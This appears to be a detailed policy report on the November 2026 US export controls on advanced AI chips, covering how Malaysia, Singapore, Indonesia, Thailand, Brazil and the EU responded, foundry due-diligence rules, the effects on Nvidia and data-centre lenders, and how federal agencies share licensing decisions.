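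According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Israel is in D:4, but the older requirement exempted countries that are also in A:6, as Israel is. Israeli chip designers face a separate restriction when they have advanced chips made abroad.

Poland and India benefited most from the changes, since they no longer face a cap and have no new requirement to meet. For Malaysia, the effect depends on the size of the order. A Malaysian university has lost the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance for small orders. A large Malaysian data-centre company no longer has to share a national cap, but it has also lost the presumption of approval that applied below the cap.

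That cap would have been tight for Malaysia, which imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, more than five times as many as the cap allowed. However, companies with validated status could have exceeded it.

Singapore's place on the list is the hardest to reconcile with its diplomatic standing. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led agreement on securing the AI supply chain. Eleven months later, BIS named Singapore as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

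### The European Union's objection to dividing its members

The Diffusion Rule put ten EU members in the partner group and the other 17 in the middle group. On 13 January 2025, when the White House unveiled the rule, the European commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected in a joint statement to limits on "selected" member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

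The division also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move between member states without export formalities. If a German company had sold its used H100s to a Polish one, EU law would have treated the sale like a domestic one, but the EAR would have treated it as a reexport to a middle-group country.

The Trump administration replaced the division of EU members with a bargain covering the whole EU. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. Washington got a promise of better security from all 27 members without ranking them, but the statement did not bind either side,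 and European companies could already buy the chips.

### Malaysia's permit and disclosure rules

Malaysia began writing its own controls well before BIS listed it. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a Malaysian permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) describes a requirement with the same scope but dates it to July 2026.

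A permit requirement gives Malaysian customs officers a reason under Malaysian law to stop a shipment. Without one, they would be looking for violations of a foreign country's rules. The requirement does not affect chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers over the internet.

The government now plans to make data centres disclose how many chips they import and how much electricity they use. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told The Star that the disclosure would cover only chips subject to US export controls. His ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had never had to report who their customers were and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Companies that provide only the building and power may not know who uses the computers.

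Operators with large Chinese customers need an American licence by 17 February 2027, but the Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data-centre bill sometime in 2027, possibly after that deadline. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements. Johari has since reminded operators that the American rule is already in force.

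Malaysian ministers have promised to comply, including Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan in a Bloomberg interview carried in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government has also said it will tell data centres not to host or serve US-blacklisted companies in the region.

### Responses in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Singapore has offered to help American inspectors. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He also said that officials know exactly where the chips in Singapore's own data centres are.

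Wong pointed out that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips in use. The American licence requirement depends mainly on where the chips go, not on the buyer's billing address. A Singaporean office can therefore pay for chips that Nvidia's suppliers deliver to an American company's data centre in Japan. The requirement will affect far fewer chips than the revenue figure suggests.

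Singapore's ministries said in a joint statement that they want "trusted access" for legitimate local companies, but they haven't said what form it should take (quoted in The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). One model is the UAE's arrangement, in which BIS exempts named buyers.

Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications and digital minister, said that the country's chip trade complied with international law and that Indonesia was both nonaligned and a friend of the United States (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). Ten days later she announced that the ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement, and officials would discuss licensing with Washington (*AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026)). She also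 asked data centres to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Asking about use goes further than a normal identity check, and an operator would need the answer to judge whether the exemption for recommender systems applies.

Some manufacturers had reportedly stopped deliveries to Indonesia by then, though Meutya said her ministry had received no official notice. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, told CNA in *US AI chip export curbs* that investors who once had to follow only Indonesian rules must now follow American ones too. He advised the government to collect data on who imports the chips and where they go, which would also help it answer US concerns.

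Thailand's central bank expected the overall effect to be limited but was still assessing it. Chinese and Japanese companies at a conference in Bangkok told the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that some possible data-centre investments were on hold. A manager at the Thai arm of CESE2, a Chinese company, said that Chinese customers had driven most of the industry's recent growth. He had heard that some operators wanted to sell their sites but might struggle to find buyers if they couldn't offer computing power. The head of Telehouse Thailand, a subsidiary of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, did not expect a direct effect on the industry.

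Brazil's government emphasised that the rule requires authorisation for sales but does not ban them, and set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effect. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), Washington listed Brazil because its data-centre industry is growing quickly and Huawei runs cloud services there, and did not accuse it of deliberately diverting chips. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) adds that the requirement could affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer.

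The most specific complaint from Brazil is about competition. ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, objects that the local subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can receive chips without a licence while their Brazilian competitors have to apply and wait. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) describes the same advantage for American cloud companies in Thailand.

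BIS can defend the difference because it can question and punish an American parent company much more easily than a Brazilian one. But the exemption doesn't help a Brazilian company that has done nothing wrong and would accept the same reporting duties. It is also hard to reconcile with President Trump's threat on 20 November to put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). If he imposed the tax, the five countries would have trouble getting chips through either local or American operators.

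### The investment at stake

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion), more than a third of the investment it approved in that period.

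*US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (Thailand Business News, 2026) values planned Thai data centre projects at 750 billion baht (about $23 billion). Indonesia reported that $10.7 billion, about an eighth of its total investment from January to September, went to a category that consists largely of data centres. Brazil's largest project is a complex in the state of Ceará for TikTok, which said in December 2025 that investment there would exceed 200 billion reais (about $38 billion).

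These figures can't be added together, because some count approvals or plans that may never lead to construction. They also include land, power equipment and ordinary cloud servers, which need no licence under the chip rules.

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is a small loss for an economy growing at about 5% a year, partly because data centres import much of their equipment and employ few people once they are running. But the scenario assumes that the disruption ends, and the losses would be larger if BIS refused most applications for several years.

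The share of this business that depends on Chinese customers is very uncertain. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data-centre capacity in South-East Asia at between 32% and 63%. Amir Hamzah said that Western companies dominate the largest data centres in Malaysia and mostly use them for their own purposes. Both could be true, since a Chinese company may own a site, rent space in it or rent chips from its owner. The November rule treats these cases differently, so a single percentage is little help in estimating how many operators will need licences.

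Projects whose main customer is a Chinese company may also have needed a licence already. If TikTok's parent, ByteDance, uses most of the computing power in Ceará, controlled chips for the site would need a licence under BIS's reading of the headquarters test, even if Brazil had never been on the list.

### Do licences push buyers towards Huawei?

David Sacks argues that buyers who are refused American chips will turn to Huawei. The same could apply to buyers who only have to wait for a licence. A data-centre company that needs American permission can't promise its customers when the chips will arrive, so it may accept a slower chip from a supplier that can guarantee a delivery date.

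Few purchases of Huawei's AI chips outside China are publicly documented. In the best-known case, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced in May 2025 a project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day. The trade ministry said the government had not endorsed the project, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The announcement came six days after BIS had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, so a shortage of American chips is unlikely to explain it.

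In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, numbering in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed any deals. The UAE showed little interest, even though it still needed American licences.

These cases only weakly support the claim that buyers will switch, but they don't refute it. Buyers may have avoided Huawei's Ascend chips because they feared American penalties. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because they were probably designed or made with American technology. Most of the evidence also comes from 2025, before Huawei doubled its output and BIS imposed the new requirement.

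#### Could Huawei supply enough chips?

Supporters of the controls reply that nobody else can supply chips in comparable numbers. Malaysia's imports show the scale of the problem. If its 275,000 Nvidia chips had each been only as fast as an H100, replacing them would have taken:

275,000 × 15,832 = 4.35 billion TPP

4.35 billion ÷ 8,000 = about 544,000 Ascend 950s

That is nearly three-quarters of the 750,000 chips Huawei plans to make in 2026, for one country of about 35 million people. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so the reply is strong for large data centres over the next year or two.

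Small buyers could turn to Huawei more easily than large ones. A ministry that wants 2,000 chips to run a trained model in its own language could get them without much effect on Huawei's supply in China. The Chinese government might think such a sale worthwhile even if a Chinese company had to wait longer, because the ministry's engineers would learn Huawei's software. The five-country requirement covers these small orders.

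Most other alternatives still depend on American technology. In 2025, the South Korean company LG chose chips from FuriosaAI, a local start-up, to run its AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes those chips, so a country that bought them to escape American controls would still rely on a factory that uses American machines.

For most companies in Malaysia or Brazil, the easiest substitute is an American cloud provider operating nearby, which can import chips without a licence. In the short term, the November rule is therefore more likely to take business from local data-centre companies than to reduce Nvidia's sales. A government that wants its own computing industry could still resent this enough to pay for an alternative.

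### Why the controls depend on other governments

American officers need local help to inspect goods abroad, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how badly that cooperation can work. The Commerce Department says it began investigating the company in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June. The two governments then jointly inspected the company's premises.

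The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. Singapore particularly wanted information from Supermicro, and Teo said the company had provided very little. Washington may have had good reasons to protect its criminal case, but Singapore will struggle to stop false customs declarations if it can't find out what the American seller knew.

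Cooperation in Indonesia is at an earlier stage. The FBI asked Indonesian police to investigate suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed. An Indonesian official said police had searched the company's local office and found server racks but no AI chips, while the police said they had not yet searched anything (The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026)).

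#### Parallel rules in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan

The controls on chipmaking equipment depend even more on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. China's lack of these machines is one of the main limits on Huawei's output, so Dutch licensing decisions achieve much of what the US government wants from its own controls.

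The Netherlands later extended its licensing to some older lithography machines. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC to its list of restricted customers, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply them.

Parallel rules have an advantage over applying American law abroad. A Japanese company can avoid American jurisdiction by removing American parts from a machine, but it can't avoid Japanese law that way. BIS recognised this in December 2024, when it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls from one of its new foreign direct product rules.

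ABC News mentions proposals from some senators to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, rather than persuade them, to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. This pressure could close gaps, since the allied rules cover fewer machines and customers than the American ones. It could also give European and Japanese companies another reason to remove American technology from their products, as commenters on the October 2022 rule predicted.

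#### Punishing countries that tolerate evasion

The November 2026 rule also relies on pressure. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion may face new licence requirements, import restrictions or a less favourable country group, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS could also add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

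Some evidence suggests that threats of this kind work. Malaysia announced its permit rule in July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. Since November 2026, Malaysia has promised to cut off blacklisted companies, Indonesia has asked data centres to check their customers and Singapore has repeated its offer to help with inspections. Malaysia and Singapore were already investigating diversion before then, so the threat doesn't fully explain their actions.

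When Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026, they showed both that Malaysia enforces its rules and that smugglers use its airports. A government that expects BIS to count such a seizure against it has a reason to look less carefully and report less of what it finds. If BIS instead approves Malaysian licence applications faster after a seizure, other governments will have a reason to report theirs.

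## How chip designers, foundries and server makers are affected

Several companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre, and most of them are outside the United States. Each must decide whether its own shipment needs a licence. Foundries and packaging companies must also judge whether a customer is telling the truth about what a chip can do.

### One H200 on its way to Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners or customers buys an H200 for its data centre in Johor. The table shows the chip's typical route under the rules now in force.

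| Step | Who has to comply | What this chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sends the design to Taiwan | Nvidia | No licence |
| A South Korean company sends the high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan | The memory maker | No licence |
| Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor and packages it with the memory | TSMC | No special foundry licence, because BIS has approved Nvidia as a designer |
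| The chip goes to a server factory in Malaysia | Whoever ships it | The licence exception for manufacturing |
| The factory sends the finished server to Johor | The server maker or seller | A licence |
| The data centre rents out the chip | The data-centre operator | A licence if restricted companies later get computing power above the limit |

Only the sale of the finished server requires a licence application here. If an American company owned the data centre, the seller could file monthly reports instead.

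Since January 2025, the manufacturing exception has also required the designers of the most powerful chips to be "approved" or "authorised". The Malaysian factory can keep receiving Nvidia's chips, but a similar chip from a Singaporean start-up without BIS approval would need a licence.

The Chinese factories of memory makers Samsung and SK hynix lost their validated end user status on 31 December 2025, so American suppliers need licences to ship them many items that previously didn't require one. BIS expected this to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

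### Why foundries must presume that a chip is controlled

Nvidia openly classifies the H200 as a controlled chip. Foundries have more trouble with customers who say that their chips aren't controlled.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that denied doing any business with Huawei.

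At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was telling foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the AI-chip limits. A customer could also order a small die, the bare piece of silicon, and have another company put it into a more powerful package. Some contracts prevented foundries from examining confidential design files.

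The due-diligence rule of January 2025 relies instead on facts that manufacturers can check. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a unless one of these conditions applies:

- The designer is approved or authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
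- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the number of transistors in a die, the company multiplies the density that the manufacturing process allows by the area of the die. For example, if a process fits 150 million transistors into a square millimetre and the die measures 180 square millimetres:

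150 million × 180 = 27 billion transistors

A die with 27 billion transistors is below the limit, but a package with two of them has 54 billion and is well above it. The foundry may not know how many dies a package will contain, so the packaging company's assurance matters.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Tesla and Boeing, and 24 packaging companies. Two of the packaging companies, KESM Industries in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil, are based in countries that BIS now considers high-risk destinations for chips.

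Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers that BIS hasn't vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, and neither it nor its ultimate parent can be based in a restricted country. It must also give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS, including the chips and quantities it buys. The foundry fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

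Designers originally had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026 to keep this status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, after which applicants can remain authorised for 180 days. It is unclear when the 180 days begin. The 2025 rule counts from the application, so a designer that applied in May 2026 would have no time left in January 2027, but the extension notice could mean that every applicant gets 180 days from the deadline.

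### What the November 2026 rule changed for designers

The new rule removes both packaging routes for designers in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and in the five newly controlled countries. According to the National Law Review, foundries have to check the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters separately. A British company's design subsidiary in Penang could lose both routes because it is in Malaysia.

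BIS also added a licence requirement for 3A090.a chips made for any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the foundry or packaging company ships them. This gives the presumption much more practical effect. The 2025 rule was written to work with the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a foundry could presume a chip was controlled and still ship it to most countries without a licence.

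The table shows the options for a designer that BIS hasn't approved, assuming that its parent is in the same country.

| Designer's country | Can it be authorised? | Packaging routes before 19 November | Packaging routes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, for now | Open | Open |
| Philippines | No | Open | Open |
| Israel | No | Open | Closed |
| Singapore | No | Open | Closed |
| China | No | Open | Closed |

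Israeli and Singaporean designers can still apply for approval, but Chinese designers can't, so foundries need a licence for every Chinese-designed chip that the presumption covers.

Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel never had authorised status under the 2025 rule, because it isn't in A:1 or A:5, but its membership of D:4 now closes the packaging routes as well. Independent start-ups have the most to lose, whereas Israeli design teams at Nvidia or Intel should be able to rely on their parent company's approval.

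TSMC is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtain US licences, and Chinese designers will mostly be limited to its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC said only that it knew about the rule and would comply. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also paused shipments for designers outside China while it checked their compliance, but TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

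Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* points out that phones, televisions and cars use chips from these processes, some of which are about ten years old. The complaint is strongest for the oldest of them. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the largest die that a lithography machine normally prints is about 858 square millimetres:

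29 million × 858 = about 25 billion transistors

A package with a single 16-nanometre die can't reach the limit of 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's V100, a very large chip from 2017 made with a slightly improved 16-nanometre process, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000, less than half the 4,800 threshold. A Malaysian designer of car chips must now seek approval for products that could not plausibly be advanced AI chips.

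BIS wrote in 2025 that a package an approved company had confirmed to be below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. It now says it made the change because the government needs to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. That concern is reasonable for Chinese designers, who have a strong incentive to misdescribe a chip, but less convincing for an Israeli or Malaysian designer whose chips an approved company packages and counts. BIS could keep the packaging routes open for single-die products at 16 nanometres without giving up much security.

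### How testing in the United States changes the route to China

An H200 for China takes a longer route than the one in the Johor example because Nvidia must import it into the United States for the 25% tariff and testing before exporting it.

This makes it hard for Asian server factories to do the final assembly. If Nvidia sent a tested chip to a factory in Malaysia, shipping the finished server to China would be a reexport from a third country, which still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia would instead have to import a finished board or server into the United States, or leave the remaining assembly to companies in China.

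The tariff is a significant cost. If it applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter, and Nvidia declared the full sale price on import, the duty would be:

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

Both assumptions probably overstate the duty.

The detour gives officials a customs record of each shipment. It also means Nvidia or its customers lose more if Beijing refuses the delivery, because the duty is not refundable. Nvidia had already recorded a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the six months to 26 July, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026).

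### Why a server made in Malaysia stays under US control

Under the "de minimis" provisions, a foreign product is usually exempt from US control if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. A server with eight H200s would often exceed that limit, but a $500,000 medical scanner with one $25,000 H200 might not, because the chip would account for only 5% of the scanner's value.

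If that calculation freed the chip from control, a smuggler could ship H200s inside expensive machines and remove them later. BIS prevents this by assessing the chip separately from the machine around it. The new data-centre control applies a version of this principle, which Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision. The chip also came under US rules because of how TSMC made it, and assembly in Malaysia doesn't change that.

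### Server makers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

A server factory's exposure depends mainly on where its customers are. A factory in Penang that sends all its servers to Texas can receive Nvidia chips under the manufacturing exception and needs no licence to ship the finished servers to the United States. A factory that sells to local companies in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand has to wait for BIS to approve each sale.

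That wait ties up money. Suppose a factory has 100 finished servers worth $300,000 each, and BIS takes three months to decide. At an annual interest rate of 8%, the cost of financing them is:

$30 million × 8% × 0.25 = $600,000

The interest is only 2% of the servers' value, so it is unlikely to ruin the business on its own. The larger danger is that the customer cancels the order and rents from an American cloud provider, leaving the factory with servers that few other local buyers can receive without a new licence.

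Server makers also have to screen customers against the Entity List, to which BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 23 November, PolicyRisk reports.

### Will Nvidia lose $44 billion to $62 billion?

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because customers were already waiting for advanced chips such as Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats both claims from TechCrunch.

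Jefferies' forecast loss equals 10% to 14% of Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue, which is about $430 billion based on the October quarter's $107.6 billion. The loss would be a smaller share of next year's revenue if Nvidia keeps growing. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri separately estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's total revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, a German article for investors.

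The new rule matters to Nvidia mostly because of the chips it sells to data centres outside China, some of which have Chinese customers. Direct sales to China matter less because Nvidia's outlook already assumed no data-centre computing revenue from the country, as Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* reports.

Jefferies and Kress can both be right if Jefferies' figure is the value of the orders that the rule blocks and Kress is describing what remains after Nvidia sells the same chips to someone else. When orders exceed supply, the loss is:

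lost sales = blocked orders − orders Nvidia could not have filled anyway

The loss is zero if the second number is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia can supply $700 billion of chips next year and the rule blocks $50 billion of orders.

| Orders before the rule | Orders left after the rule | Nvidia's sales after the rule | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $750 billion | $700 billion | None |
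| $720 billion | $670 billion | $670 billion | $30 billion |
| $680 billion | $630 billion | $630 billion | $50 billion |

In the first row, the rule changes who gets the chips but not how many Nvidia sells, because other customers are waiting to buy them. In the last row, Nvidia had no waiting customers, so it loses every blocked order.

Kress gave more evidence for the first case on 1 December, after returning to her job as chief financial officer. She said most of the large cloud companies that might have served Chinese customers had told Nvidia that other customers wanted the capacity. Nvidia had raised its forecast for revenue growth next fiscal year from 70% to 75% even after taking the rule into account, 聯合新聞網 reports. Even at that rate, she said, customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply.

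A higher forecast is better evidence than a general reassurance, because investors can check it against later results. But the replacement customers also need data centres with enough electricity to run the chips. Kress said that American data centres planned for 2027 had arranged roughly enough power, but that only some of the power for early 2028 was settled. If those sites are delayed or spending on AI falls, a blocked order in Malaysia is more likely to become a lost sale.

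The replacement buyer must also want the same product, and a cloud company waiting for Vera Rubin may not want an older H200 that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia's promise about total revenue also doesn't help a Malaysian operator whose chips go to a company in Texas. TSMC may be able to fill its newest production lines with other orders, but a Chinese designer that loses access to them has no comparable foundry to use.

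### Risks for data-centre lenders

Banks and investment funds lend money for data centres expecting customers to rent the chips for several years. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that licensing problems can delay a project, reduce its revenue and lower the value of the assets that secure the loan. The borrower may then struggle to make its payments or refinance the debt.

Suppose a data centre earns $150 million a year before debt payments of $100 million, and a Chinese company provides 40% of those earnings. If the operator doesn't get a licence by 17 February 2027 and stops serving that customer, its earnings would fall to $90 million a year, too little to cover the debt payments, until it found another customer to make up the difference.

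| What happens over the following year | Earnings before debt payments | Earnings ÷ debt payments |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese customer stays under a licence | $150 million | 1.5 |
| A replacement arrives after six months | $120 million | 1.2 |
| No replacement arrives | $90 million | 0.9 |

In the last case, the data centre can't pay its lenders from that year's earnings. Real losses could be larger, because some costs stay the same when the chips are idle.

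Seizing the chips would only partly protect the lender. In Malaysia, selling them to another local company would require a licence, but an American-owned company could buy them if the seller filed the required reports. Having fewer eligible buyers usually lowers the price, especially if several operators fail at the same time.

Dechert advises lenders to examine how much a project depends on particular customers and licences, and to require information when the project's ownership or customers change. A lender could, for example, release money for the chips only after BIS has approved their export. That protects the lender, but the operator may lose its place in the queue for chips while it waits for approval.

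Smaller cloud companies are less able to absorb such delays. Kress said rising financing costs had already made some of them reconsider how much they could afford to build, though she didn't attribute this to the new rule. Nvidia checks when their sites will be ready, whether they can pay for the equipment and who will rent it. It says these companies account for much less of its business than the large cloud providers do, and that the foreign ones account for especially little. Nvidia could therefore meet its revenue forecast even if several of them defaulted on their loans.

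## How federal agencies share the decision, and where they disagreed in 2025 and 2026

A lender waiting for BIS to approve an export is usually waiting for other departments too. BIS issues licences, publishes the Entity List and signs the rules, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy take part in all three kinds of decision. (The administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Each kind has its own procedure, and Commerce controls some more than others.

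### How a licence application can reach the President

President Clinton set the licensing procedure in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995). State, Defense and Energy may review any licence application that BIS receives. The order also named the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a reviewer, which became part of the State Department in 1999.

The order is older than the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress endorsed it. According to the act's text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, it is the "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the order. That wording expresses an opinion and doesn't bind the President.

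The order allows 90 days for an application on which the departments disagree all the way up.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and send it to the other departments | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommend approval or denial | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decide a disagreement in the Operating Committee | The committee's chair, whom Commerce appoints | 14 | 53 |
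| Appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 |
| Vote in the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Any department that lost the vote | 5 | 74 |
| Vote in the Export Administration Review Board | Heads of the departments, by majority | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Any department that lost the vote | 5 | 90 |

Suppose Defense wants to refuse a shipment of 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, while Commerce, State and Energy want to approve it. The chair of the Operating Committee considers the recommendations, decides alone, and approves the shipment. Defense then has five days to appeal in writing. A Senate-confirmed official has to sign the appeal and cite the law and regulation that support it. The assistant secretaries vote three to one against Defense, and the department heads also vote against it. The Defense Secretary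 can then write to the President.

No department has a veto under this system, but any of them can take a case to the President if its leaders keep pressing their objection. If the other three departments all oppose a licence, they can overturn the Commerce chair's approval. The order doesn't specify what happens if the four departments split two against two.

Commerce's main advantage is that its official makes the first decision on a disputed application, so the other departments have to act quickly to change it. A department that sends no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection.

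A decision can also take longer than 90 days. The count starts only when Commerce registers a complete application, and it pauses while the applicant collects more information, officials check the foreign buyer, or the State Department seeks assurances from another government. The President has no deadline. The order gives companies no right to enforce its time limits in court, so exporters could not sue BIS over the backlog it built up in 2025.

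### How departments vote on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury, according to BIS's official procedure, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

Any member of the committee can propose a company for the list. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list. When the Treasury takes part, three of the five votes are enough to add a company, even if Commerce votes no.

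A dissatisfied member can appeal to the same two higher bodies that hear licence disputes, and then to the President. A proposal that doesn't get a majority by the deadline also moves up a level. The Treasury votes only at the first level, because the 1995 order didn't make it a member of the higher bodies.

The same committee approves validated end users, but with the voting rules reversed. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but needs only a majority to withdraw approval. Both sets of rules make it easier to restrict a company than to relax a restriction.

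Commerce's power lies in its control over timing before and after the vote. The 30 days begin only when its chair circulates the proposal, and the chair has no deadline for doing so. Once the committee has decided, BIS drafts the change to the list, again with no deadline. A final decision counts as every department's consent to publication, so no further review is needed. But exporters don't have to follow the entry until BIS publishes it.

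The committee can also avoid publication by having BIS send an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The letter can take effect much faster than a listing, but other sellers can still supply the customer unless they get letters too.

### How a draft rule passes through the White House budget office

Changes to the regulations follow Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which covers most of the government's significant rules. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of non-defence goods, so it covers BIS's chip controls.

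BIS sends its draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), where a regulatory office circulates it to the other departments for comment. The office normally has up to 90 days. OMB's director can add 30 days once, and the head of the agency that wrote the draft can ask for more time. OMB can also return a draft for further work, with written reasons. If the departments still can't agree, the President decides, or the Vice President does at his request.

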